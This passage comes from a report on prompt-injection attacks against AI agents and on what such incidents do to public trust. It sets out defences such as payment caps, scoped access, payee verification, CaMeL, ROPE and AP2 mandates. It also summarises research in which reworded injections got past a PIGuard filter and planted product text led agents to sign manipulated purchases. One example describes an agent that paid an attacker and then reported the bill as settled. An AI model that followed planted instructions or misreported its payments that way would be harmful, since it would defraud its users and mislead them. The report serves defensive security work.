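| No payments to new payees | 0 × 6 × $2,000 | $0 to a new account |

Blocking new payees looks like the best limit, but a dishonest supplier already on the list can still overcharge. A lower payment cap makes more work for employees, who must handle every genuine bill above it.

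The formula holds only if software enforces the payment limits. If the company usually makes 40 payments an hour but the system allows 400, the ceiling is $4.8 million. The company may also take longer than six hours to notice, since a redirected payment can look normal until the supplier sends a reminder. Over 30 days at 40 payments an hour, the formula gives $57.6 million, probably more than the wholesaler has in the bank. A company that can't count on noticing quickly should also cap the daily total, even though this will delay some legitimate payments on busy days.

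The most data an attacker can steal is the number of records each request can reach multiplied by the number of requests made before detection. Zenity estimated that its Copilot Studio replica could leak about 100 rows at a time, so 300 emails could expose about 30,000 records. If each request could reach only one record, the same emails would expose at most 300. Reducing the records per request is usually more useful than faster detection, because one request may otherwise be enough to copy the whole database, and detection can't undo the copying.

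### Limiting what the agent can reach

The surest way to limit the damage is to let the agent see only the records of the customer it is serving. When a customer logs in, the company's software can attach her customer number to every lookup, so the model never chooses whose record to open. An attacker who manipulates the conversation then gets only that customer's records.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested a shopping agent that looked up payment cards by email address, which let the model choose whose card to retrieve. Text planted in a product description got the agent to look up another, fictional user's card in 90% of 50 trials. Their remedy replaces the email address with a single-use token tied to the login session, so the agent cannot specify another account.

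This restriction doesn't suit every agent. The sales agent in ForcedLeak worked for an employee who had good reason to look at many leads. A customer-service agent that can access only one account can't help a woman who manages her father's orders until somebody gives her permission.

Code outside the model should also decide whether a customer has proved her identity. A working email check would have stopped the reset requests in the Meta attack, no matter how the attacker phrased them. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points companies to established deterministic controls, which apply the same rule every time. But a fixed rule doesn't allow sensible exceptions, so some honest customers will have to wait for an employee.

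### Checking payments outside the agent

Blocking new payees achieves little if the agent can change an existing payee's account number. *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, a July 2026 article by the payment-security company Eftsure, recommends confirming both new payees and changed bank details through a separate channel. At the wholesaler, an employee could call the supplier on a number already in the company's records. To pass this check, a criminal who had altered the invoice and the agent's notes would also need to be able to answer calls to that number.

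Eftsure has an interest in selling payment checks and gives no figures for how much fraud this one prevents. The reasoning is still sound, because the call gives the company evidence it can't get from the invoice. Calling takes staff time and may delay a new supplier's first payment, but most suppliers rarely change banks, so staff should need to make few calls.

An employee could instead approve every payment. At two minutes each, 40 payments would take 80 minutes, so one person couldn't keep up with the agent and the company would lose much of the automation it had paid for. Somebody who has approved hundreds of ordinary payments may also stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. It makes more sense to require approval only for large or unusual payments.

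Even then, the employee should see the actual account number and amount, not just the agent's description of them. The approval request must also go to somebody other than the person giving the agent orders, unlike in the ServiceNow demonstration, where the impostor could approve the attack. Eftsure mentions another failure in Amazon's programming agent Kiro, where text hidden on a web page could change the agent's settings and run code despite an approval prompt Amazon had intended as protection.

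### Closing the way out

To keep data from leaving, a company can restrict its agent to a list of approved destinations. *The Framing Gap* (2026) points out that such a list works however an attacker words the instruction, but also blocks legitimate traffic to other sites. If the kettle shop changed couriers, for example, its agent couldn't check deliveries until somebody added the new courier's website to the list.

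The software must also enforce the list correctly, which Salesforce's Trusted URLs failed to do in SalesBleed. A list of websites also doesn't help if the agent can email the data out in an ordinary reply, as the Copilot Studio replica did.

Once the company detects an attack, it needs to stop the agent and cancel its access tokens, because a thief who has copied a token can keep using it after the agent stops. Even a fast response may not prevent data theft. Klue disabled its affected systems the day after the attacker planted the malicious code, but the attacker still took Huntress's prices and sales notes.

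Tokens that expire after an hour also limit the damage from thefts that nobody has noticed, provided the thief can't renew them. But software must keep renewing the tokens, and a failed renewal can interrupt service. A company that cancels tokens at the first suspicious sign will sometimes stop all customer refunds over a false alarm.

### A filter that stopped every fixed attack

Many companies also filter what their agents read. *AutoDojo* gives them a good reason to keep their other limits even if the filter does well in a test. It tested ten defences, including PIGuard, a filter that scores each sentence and removes those that look like prompt injection.

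The PIGuard defence stopped all the fixed attacks on the simulated bank. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the attacks over six rounds. They told it how many times each version had succeeded but nothing about the defence. A real thief could get similar information by counting the payments that arrived. With GPT-4o-mini running the agent, the adapted attacks succeeded in 56.3% of the banking tests, not far below the 67.4% with no defence.

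In one example, the fixed attack put a message addressed to the AI inside a bill, and the PIGuard filter removed most of the message. The adapted attack looked like ordinary billing information with the attacker's account number, so PIGuard left it in place. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

Five other models did much better than GPT-4o-mini, which is an old model. With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks on these five succeeded in 0.7% to 13.2% of the banking tests. The filter is only part of the reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, but adapted attacks on it succeeded only 2.1% of the time even without a defence.

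When nobody was attacking, the PIGuard filter did not reduce the number of banking tasks that any of the five main models completed. In the simulated travel service, however, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 65% to 25%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 80% to 5%, because the filter deleted harmless text that the agent needed.

Users can reduce the risk by giving the agent more specific instructions, though this means doing more of the work themselves. Across the three simulated settings, adapted attacks got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 54.2% of tests where the user had the agent take its instructions from a document, but in 17.3% where the user specified everything. The first figure is imprecise because it comes from 24 tests.

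### Keeping planted text from choosing actions

A different approach is to assume that planted text will sometimes fool a model, and to keep that text from determining which tools the agent uses. CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and others published in 2025, does this with two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model, the planner, receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program for the job. The other, the reader, extracts details from outside text but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each detail came from and who may see it.

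Suppose the user asks this agent to pay her water bill. The planner writes a program that opens the bill, gets the amount and account number from the reader, and makes one payment. If the bill contains a hidden instruction to empty her savings account, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step for that.

Hidden text in a bill could still make the model that reads it return the criminal's account number. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separating the models protects the choice of actions, but protecting the details of those actions requires additional rules. For example, the company could refuse to pay an account listed on a bill unless its number matches the supplier's saved record.

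With such rules in place, no fixed or adapted attack succeeded against CaMeL in the AutoDojo banking tests. The table below shows the adapted attacks and how many of the 16 ordinary banking jobs each model completed when not under attack.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | With PIGuard | With CaMeL | Jobs completed, no defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 56.3% | 0% | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
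| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.4% | 6.3% | 0% | 10 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 13.2% | 9.0% | 0% | 15 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0% | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

CaMeL did not stop every attack outside the banking tests; in the travel tests, 5% of attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded. Across all three settings, the models completed 26% to 53% of their ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63% to 90% without a defence.

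*The Framing Gap* also found that a simpler defense, splitting the agent into a planner and a reader, gave strong protection. Reworded attempts to steal data succeeded 32.5% of the time against SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, but never against the split. The reader had no access to the secret, so it could not reveal it even if it followed the attacker's instructions.

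Researchers disagree about how much usefulness an agent loses with CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. AutoDojo's results only partly support this. GPT-5.4-mini completed twice as many tasks with CaMeL as GPT-4o-mini did. But DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the best of the five models without a defence, went from completing 89.5% of tasks to 38.6% with CaMeL, so a more capable model evidently doesn't guarantee a small loss.

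Someone also has to write CaMeL's rules. AutoDojo didn't test CaMeL on a more open-ended set of tasks because each setting would have needed its own extensive rules. In earlier results from a team that included three of the AutoDojo researchers, CaMeL completed none of those tasks with any model. This makes the design more promising for an agent that pays regular bills than for one that must handle whatever customers ask.

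ROPE, a newer design by some of the AutoDojo researchers, may interfere less with ordinary work. It blocks a sensitive tool call if a detail such as the account number came from untrusted text rather than the user. ROPE stopped every banking attack on GPT-4o-mini, and the model still completed 8 of the 16 ordinary jobs, compared with 9 without a defence. But in the simulated workplace chat, 11.4% of adapted attacks on the same model succeeded.

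### Signed permission to pay

The measures described above depend on the company that runs the agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, also lets sellers and payment companies check a shopper's permission. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association. The alliance is using AP2 and a Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent to develop standards for agent payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

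AP2 uses digital signatures, which prove that the holder of a particular key approved a document and that nobody has changed it since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these signed authorisations "mandates". A checkout mandate covers what the shopper is buying, and a payment mandate covers how she pays. Both contain a code calculated from the seller's signed basket, so a thief can't reuse her approval of one basket to pay for another.

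If the shopper is present, her agent fills the basket and the seller signs it. She then sees the final purchase on a screen that no language model controls, and approves it there. The company holding her card details releases a payment credential only after checking the signed approval.

A shopper can also authorise a purchase in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying shoes when the price falls below $100. The shopper approves the conditions, and the agent later signs the final purchase with its own key. Ordinary code at the seller and the card-details provider checks that the purchase meets the shopper's conditions. AP2 recommends making this permission expire as soon as the task allows.

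AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore relies on the signed conditions to limit the harm. For example, a permission for one purchase below $100 should keep the loss below $100, even if nobody notices the compromise for a month.

That ceiling would fail if a compromised agent could use the same permission repeatedly. AP2 forbids the agent from approving overlapping purchases, but says only that payment companies "may" reject them. A careful payment company should reject them, since it can't rely on the agent to obey. AP2 is also less useful for the wholesaler because, according to its documentation, it initially supports card payments, with real-time bank transfers planned for later.

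### Valid signatures on manipulated purchases

A signature proves what the shopper or her agent approved, but not that the agent chose it for a good reason. In January 2026, Debi, Zhu and Gupta tested this weakness in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping agent that followed AP2, ran it on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes.

In ten trials with ordinary product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. After the researchers planted instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's requirements. In ten separate trials, the researchers posed as a malicious user seeking other customers' data and obtained it twice.

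Debi and colleagues concluded that an attacker can get a valid signature on a purchase the shopper didn't intend. This follows from the way AP2 works, but their experiment measured rankings and exposed data, not completed payments. A shopper who saw the wrong shoes on the final screen could still have refused to sign.

Louck and colleagues came closer to showing the whole attack. They tested the sample software for AP2 version 0.2 with its default model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In 28 of 50 trials (56%), planted text led to a validly signed basket with an item the shopper hadn't seen, a changed price or a wrong total. The researchers had improved the planted text over three rounds, and the earlier versions had succeeded in 14% and 34% of trials. No real shoppers took part, so the trials didn't measure how many would have noticed the change before paying.

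Louck and colleagues attacked sample software that left AP2's spending conditions empty. AP2's version for purchases made while the shopper is absent includes a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount, so they applied those checks to manipulated purchases made by 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 redirected payments. A maximum set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated payments, but it allowed all 597 purchases with an unwanted extra item because the total hadn't changed. Comparing the basket with the products the shopper had seen would catch the extra items.

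*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) also found that valid signatures don't guarantee that a purchase reflects the shopper's wishes. The researchers built their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment was available. Their attacks are demonstrations too, and don't measure how much real shoppers have lost.

A false claim about a product is harder to catch than a changed basket. Louck and colleagues used product descriptions to suggest things like a cheaper item no longer being available. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 1.2%. The basket listed a real product at its advertised price, so comparing it with the seller's listing revealed nothing wrong.

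The researchers proposed that the shopper confirm any choice more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated choices they checked. It also interrupted all 16 honest requests for a more expensive product without a set budget, but none of the eight with one. Setting a budget therefore avoids needless questions, but the agent could still spend up to that amount on the wrong product without asking.

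## Do such incidents reduce trust in AI agents generally?

Such incidents probably reduce trust in AI agents generally, but no known study has measured how a real compromise changes the views of people who were not its victims. In experiments, people who read that one AI system has failed tend to expect others to fail too. Yet consumers and companies adopted agents quickly in 2026, even though many consumers said they wouldn't let an agent handle their money.

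### Whose trust, and in what?

Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent gives a customer's address to a stranger. The customer may lose trust in the company and stop buying from it. She may distrust only its agent, and keep buying but phone whenever she needs help. Or she may refuse to deal with any company's agent, which would also hurt businesses that had nothing to do with the leak.

After an incident, the trust people report in surveys, their use of agents and companies' deployment of them can move in different directions. A customer might tell a pollster that she would never give an agent her card details, then let one book a train ticket when she is in a hurry. She may also use an agent she distrusts because the company offers nothing else, as some locked-out Instagram users found. Companies decide whether to keep their agents mostly by looking at costs and complaints.

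*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most trust studies cover AI systems that recommend or inform, rather than agents that act. When an agent sends an email or changes a file, its user has to judge both whether it should have acted and whether it did the job correctly.

### Does one failure make people suspect other AI systems?

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides the best evidence, from 13 experiments with 3,724 people in total. In a typical experiment, some participants read that an algorithm used by one US state had miscalculated people's benefits, and others read the same story about a human employee. They then rated how likely another state's algorithm, or employee, was to make the same kind of mistake, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

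| Work that went wrong | Average rating, another algorithm | Average rating, another person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security benefits | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks, rated by technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Benefits for families | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

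These effects are small to medium. The effect size d is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. With d = 0.36, a randomly chosen person who read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With d = 0.65, the figure would be about 68%.

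Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to participants seeing algorithms as much more alike than people are, and so treating one algorithm's failure as information about the rest. When the researchers told participants that different states used very different algorithms, the average rating for another algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as the rating for another person. This suggests that participants were not simply hostile to algorithms.

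These experiments show that suspicion spreads further between algorithms than between people, but they don't show how much reading about a failure reduced trust, because everyone in these comparisons had read about one. After reading about a failed algorithm, participants were modestly less willing to apply for disability benefits in a state that used one (d = 0.27), but on average they still leaned towards applying. People may use a system they expect to make mistakes if they need what it provides.

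Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, ran four experiments in different settings and also found that people generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human errors. Participants seemed to think AI was inflexible and couldn't learn from its mistakes. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied whether distrust spreads between algorithms that do unrelated jobs. According to a later summary by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use the others.

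Biswas and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If they rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task, they typically started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. But they adjusted their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified. If the results warranted cutting an estimate from 90% to 70%, a typical participant would have stopped at about 80%. An incident may therefore reduce trust less at first than it should, and trust may recover slowly even if the AI performs well afterwards.

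One study suggests that an employee who works with an AI agent may absorb some of the blame for a failure. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician performed badly, trust in the technician fell, but trust in the AI did not change measurably. The study did not test whether the difference between these two results was significant.

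### How close are these experiments to a hijacked agent?

The closest study is *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024). Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind with its work. A comparison group read about an assistant that installed ordinary software, so this design does show the effect of the bad behaviour.

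Participants rated how likely chatbot assistants in general were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.74 after the harmless story and 3.93 after the harmful one. For human assistants, it rose from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general. One AI's behaviour still damaged the reputation of all AIs, but one person's did not damage that of all humans.

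But this chatbot intended to cause harm, whereas a compromised agent follows an attacker's instructions. The government algorithms in the other experiments made calculation errors. No participants in these experiments were told that a thief had hijacked a company's agent, so the results can't establish how far distrust would spread.

People might blame the thief, or the company that gave the agent too much access, and think no worse of other agents. They might also trust agents in general less, with some reason, because prompt injection is a weakness that agents share. A reassurance that the systems have little in common, like the one that worked for Longoni and colleagues, would be misleading if two companies' agents ran on the same model. It may be doubtful even when the models differ, because CAISI found families of attacks that worked across many different models.

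A company's explanation of an incident could also shift distrust between that company and AI agents generally. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm. In one of their experiments, suspicion spread further from one algorithm to another (5.14) than from one brand to another (4.21). A company that blames its AI might therefore protect its own name but reduce trust in other companies' agents. After the Instagram takeovers, Meta instead defended its assistant and blamed separate code. That explanation was probably right, but it also suited Meta, which would launch another agent in September.

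### What people say about agents and money

Surveys in 2026 found plenty of interest in AI agents but much less willingness to let them make payments. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,299 US adults, which found that people wanted familiar financial protections once payments were involved.

Europeans seem warier still. *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (Salivio, 2026) describes a five-country survey for the payment company Ecommpay. About 59% of consumers had heard of using agents for online purchases, but only 13.9% wanted one to complete purchases with their approval. In research by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, 13% of consumers would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data. Willingness fell as the AI became more autonomous.

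In a YouGov poll for the payments company ACI Worldwide, 60% of respondents said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after a single mistake, and 69% said they would not trust AI even when it followed rules they had set (Mitchell, *UK consumers wary of AI shopping agents & payments*, 2026). Only 19% trusted AI with everyday purchases, compared with 55% who trusted a human expert (Digital Transactions, *A Survey Shows a Need to Bolster Trust in Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

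YouGov questioned these 2,080 people between 19 and 22 June, about three weeks after the Instagram takeovers became news. Without an identical poll from May, there is no way to tell whether opinion had changed after the takeovers. The 60% is also based on people's predictions of their own behavior, which they probably made without considering the time it would take to do the agent's work themselves.

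Some evidence suggests that visible mistakes change how much people use AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people used an AI to make diagrams, and the researchers set its error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used it less. This is a poor safeguard against a compromised agent, because its user may see no error. If the agent pays a criminal and reports that the water bill is settled, the customer sees what looks like another successful payment.

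### Customers and investors after ordinary data breaches

Ordinary data breaches have a longer record than compromised AI agents, and reactions to them are often limited. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that share prices fell by about 0.6% on average on the day a company's breach became public, and that the effect soon faded. For most companies, a drop that small is hard to distinguish from normal price movements. It also reflects what investors expect the breach to cost the company, which can be very little even if customers are furious.

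Customers may change how they deal with a company without leaving it. *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) studied a retailer that sold through several channels. After the retailer announced a breach, customers spent less and moved from the affected channel to the others, though the most loyal customers reacted least. By analogy, people might respond to a compromised chat agent by phoning instead, in which case the company would still make the sale but without the savings it bought the agent for.

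Retail data breaches are an imperfect comparison. Customers may find it harder to forgive an agent that actively helps a thief by handing over an account than a retailer that fails to protect card numbers.

### What do 10 million Muse accounts prove?

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the company launched its consumer agent Muse on 8 September 2026. This was a little over three months after the Instagram takeovers became public. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half.

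Some users of Meta's Muse trusted it with money. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said demand was so high he had to get the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits. Users were also connecting Muse to their email and calendars, which Zuckerberg took as a sign that they trusted its security, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*.

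This is good evidence that the takeovers did not stop large numbers of people from trying another Meta agent. It does not show that trust was unharmed, because nobody knows how many people would have joined without the takeovers. The takeovers might have reduced the number of new accounts by zero or by several million.

The people who joined are also a small and unusual group. Ten million is less than 3% of the population of the US and Canada, so Muse could reach that number even if most people refused to use it. Many Muse users may never have heard of the takeovers, which affected at most 20,225 users by Meta's count. Others may have heard and decided that a support chatbot's missing email check didn't matter for a new product.

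Opening an account is weak evidence of trust. The Information reported in *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week, based on internal data from the first weeks after the launch. In October, Zuckerberg told investors that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it daily, and he had an incentive to present the figures as a sign of trust. The figures also came before the November reports about unexplained bank balances in Muse's messages.

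Meta could learn more by comparing Instagram users who received a breach notice with similar users who did not, to see which group was more likely to join Muse and connect a bank account. This comparison would miss people who had read about the takeovers in the news, but it would be far more informative than a total.

### Companies that pulled back

A survey by the communications company Sinch suggests that businesses often withdraw AI agents. *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) found that 62% of large companies had customer communication agents in operation, and that nearly three in four had shut down or rolled back an agent after deploying it. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that the survey covered 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries and that exposure of customer data was the leading reason for these withdrawals.

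*When AI customer support fails, here's how you pay the price*, a syndicated article produced by Sinch and carried by the Miami Herald, says that agents disclosed personal information in 31% of failures. After failures, 34% of companies reported damage to their reputation and customers' trust that was permanent or hard to undo.

An agent can reveal personal data by mistake, so the survey doesn't show how many companies had been attacked. A rollback could mean anything from restoring last week's version to abandoning the project. The companies estimated the loss of trust themselves, and the survey didn't measure what customers did. Sinch also sells the communications infrastructure that it presents as the remedy.

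Companies with the most mature safeguards were more likely to have withdrawn an agent (81%). Sinch's article suggests that this is because better monitoring reveals more problems. That is plausible, since a company that never checks what its agent discloses won't see a reason to switch it off.

Having to withdraw an AI agent doesn't seem to deter companies from investing in the technology. In Latin America, 82% of companies had shut down or rolled back an agent, yet 99% planned to spend more on AI communications in 2026, according to Sinch. They evidently see a failure as a reason to repair or replace an agent, and rarely to do without one.

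The named cases fit this pattern, since each company cut back a particular power and kept its agents. Meta closed its Instagram recovery service and launched Muse a few months later. ServiceNow removed one powerful example agent, Salesforce began requiring approval for risky Slack actions, and Bankr blocked Grok's account from giving its agent orders. There is no well-documented case of a company giving up agents because an outsider compromised one. Some companies also restrict agents before anything has gone wrong, as Bank of America did with outside agents.

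### Will incidents slow adoption?

One incident could slow the adoption of agents broadly because they share a weakness. A bank that reads about a hijacked payment agent at another company has reason to be cautious about its own. *Spillover Effects in Age of Gen AI* (2026) describes several ways in which one organisation's AI crisis can harm others that use the technology, but it offers a framework and doesn't measure the effect. Suspicion also matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent is useful only if people give it access. A payment agent, for example, could do little if a large theft persuaded customers to disconnect their bank accounts.

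People who expect convenience to outweigh the fear of theft can point to email. Criminals have used it to steal billions of dollars from businesses, but businesses still use it. Muse's growth and the spending plans in Latin America suggest that people may keep using agents too. Most users will never suffer a theft but will save time every day, and the experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests that they will be slow to revise a good opinion of agents.

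These arguments concern different uses of agents, so they conflict less than they seem to. People may let an agent compare products but refuse to let it pay for them. The surveys and the rollbacks both suggest that incidents will mostly limit what agents are allowed to do, with less effect on how many people use them. A large enough theft could change that, but the thefts so far have been too small to show whether it would.

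Some loss of trust would be useful. Researchers who study automation call trust calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its reliability justifies. Nobody can yet prevent every prompt injection, so a customer who trusted agents completely would be better calibrated if she read about the Grok theft and set a spending limit on hers.

General suspicion of AI agents is much less useful. It may lead a customer to stop asking an agent about opening hours, which carries almost no risk, and it falls on careful and careless companies alike. If customers can't tell which shops verify a new account number before sending money to it, a shop gains no extra business by paying for that check and has less reason to continue it. Distrust can make agents safer only if customers know what failed and which other agents have the same fault.

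### Winning trust back

A useful disclosure would therefore explain which power the attacker used and what the company has changed. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) argue that people trust an algorithm more after an error if they think it can learn from the error. This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that suspicion spreads partly because people think AI can't learn. But a company should be careful about saying that its agent has learned from an attack, because that isn't necessarily true. Its engineers add a check, and the next attack may get around it, as SalesBleed did a year after ForcedLeak.

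If each report of an incident makes people more suspicious of all agents, disclosure also hurts other companies, and the whole industry has an interest in silence. Companies should still disclose incidents, because customers whose data has leaked need the warning and other companies need to look for the same flaw. But the reports should be precise, because "this form let strangers give the agent instructions" is less likely to make readers suspect every agent than "AI leaks customer data".

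Access to a human probably helps. In *Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures*, participants went through a simulated service failure with either a human agent or a chatbot. The human agents softened their negative opinions, while the chatbot made them worse. The experiment did not involve theft, but it is relevant to the Instagram victims who had only automated support.

A human supervisor may also keep suspicion from spreading. When Longoni and colleagues told participants that a person would make the final decision in the second state, the average expectation of error fell from 5.39 to 4.30. Companies could abuse this result by advertising human oversight that consists of one employee approving hundreds of payments. Customers would feel safer even though they were no better protected, and they would have good reason to be angry after the next theft.

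The effect of compensation is harder to judge because there is little evidence about AI incidents. Goode, Hoehle and colleagues (2017), in *User Compensation as a Data Breach Recovery Action*, followed 144 Sony customers after the company's 2011 data breach. Customers reported a lower intention to buy again when their compensation differed from what they had expected, even when it was more generous. A company may therefore do better to say early what it will offer than to surprise customers later.

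For payment agents, a refund guarantee made before any theft may matter more. People use credit cards with shops they know nothing about because they can dispute a charge if the goods never arrive. A guaranteed refund would similarly let a customer use an agent she doesn't fully trust. The new terms at Citibank and Wells Fargo instead treat whatever her agent does as her own act, so a customer who has read them could sensibly refuse to let an agent pay even if she thinks highly of it.
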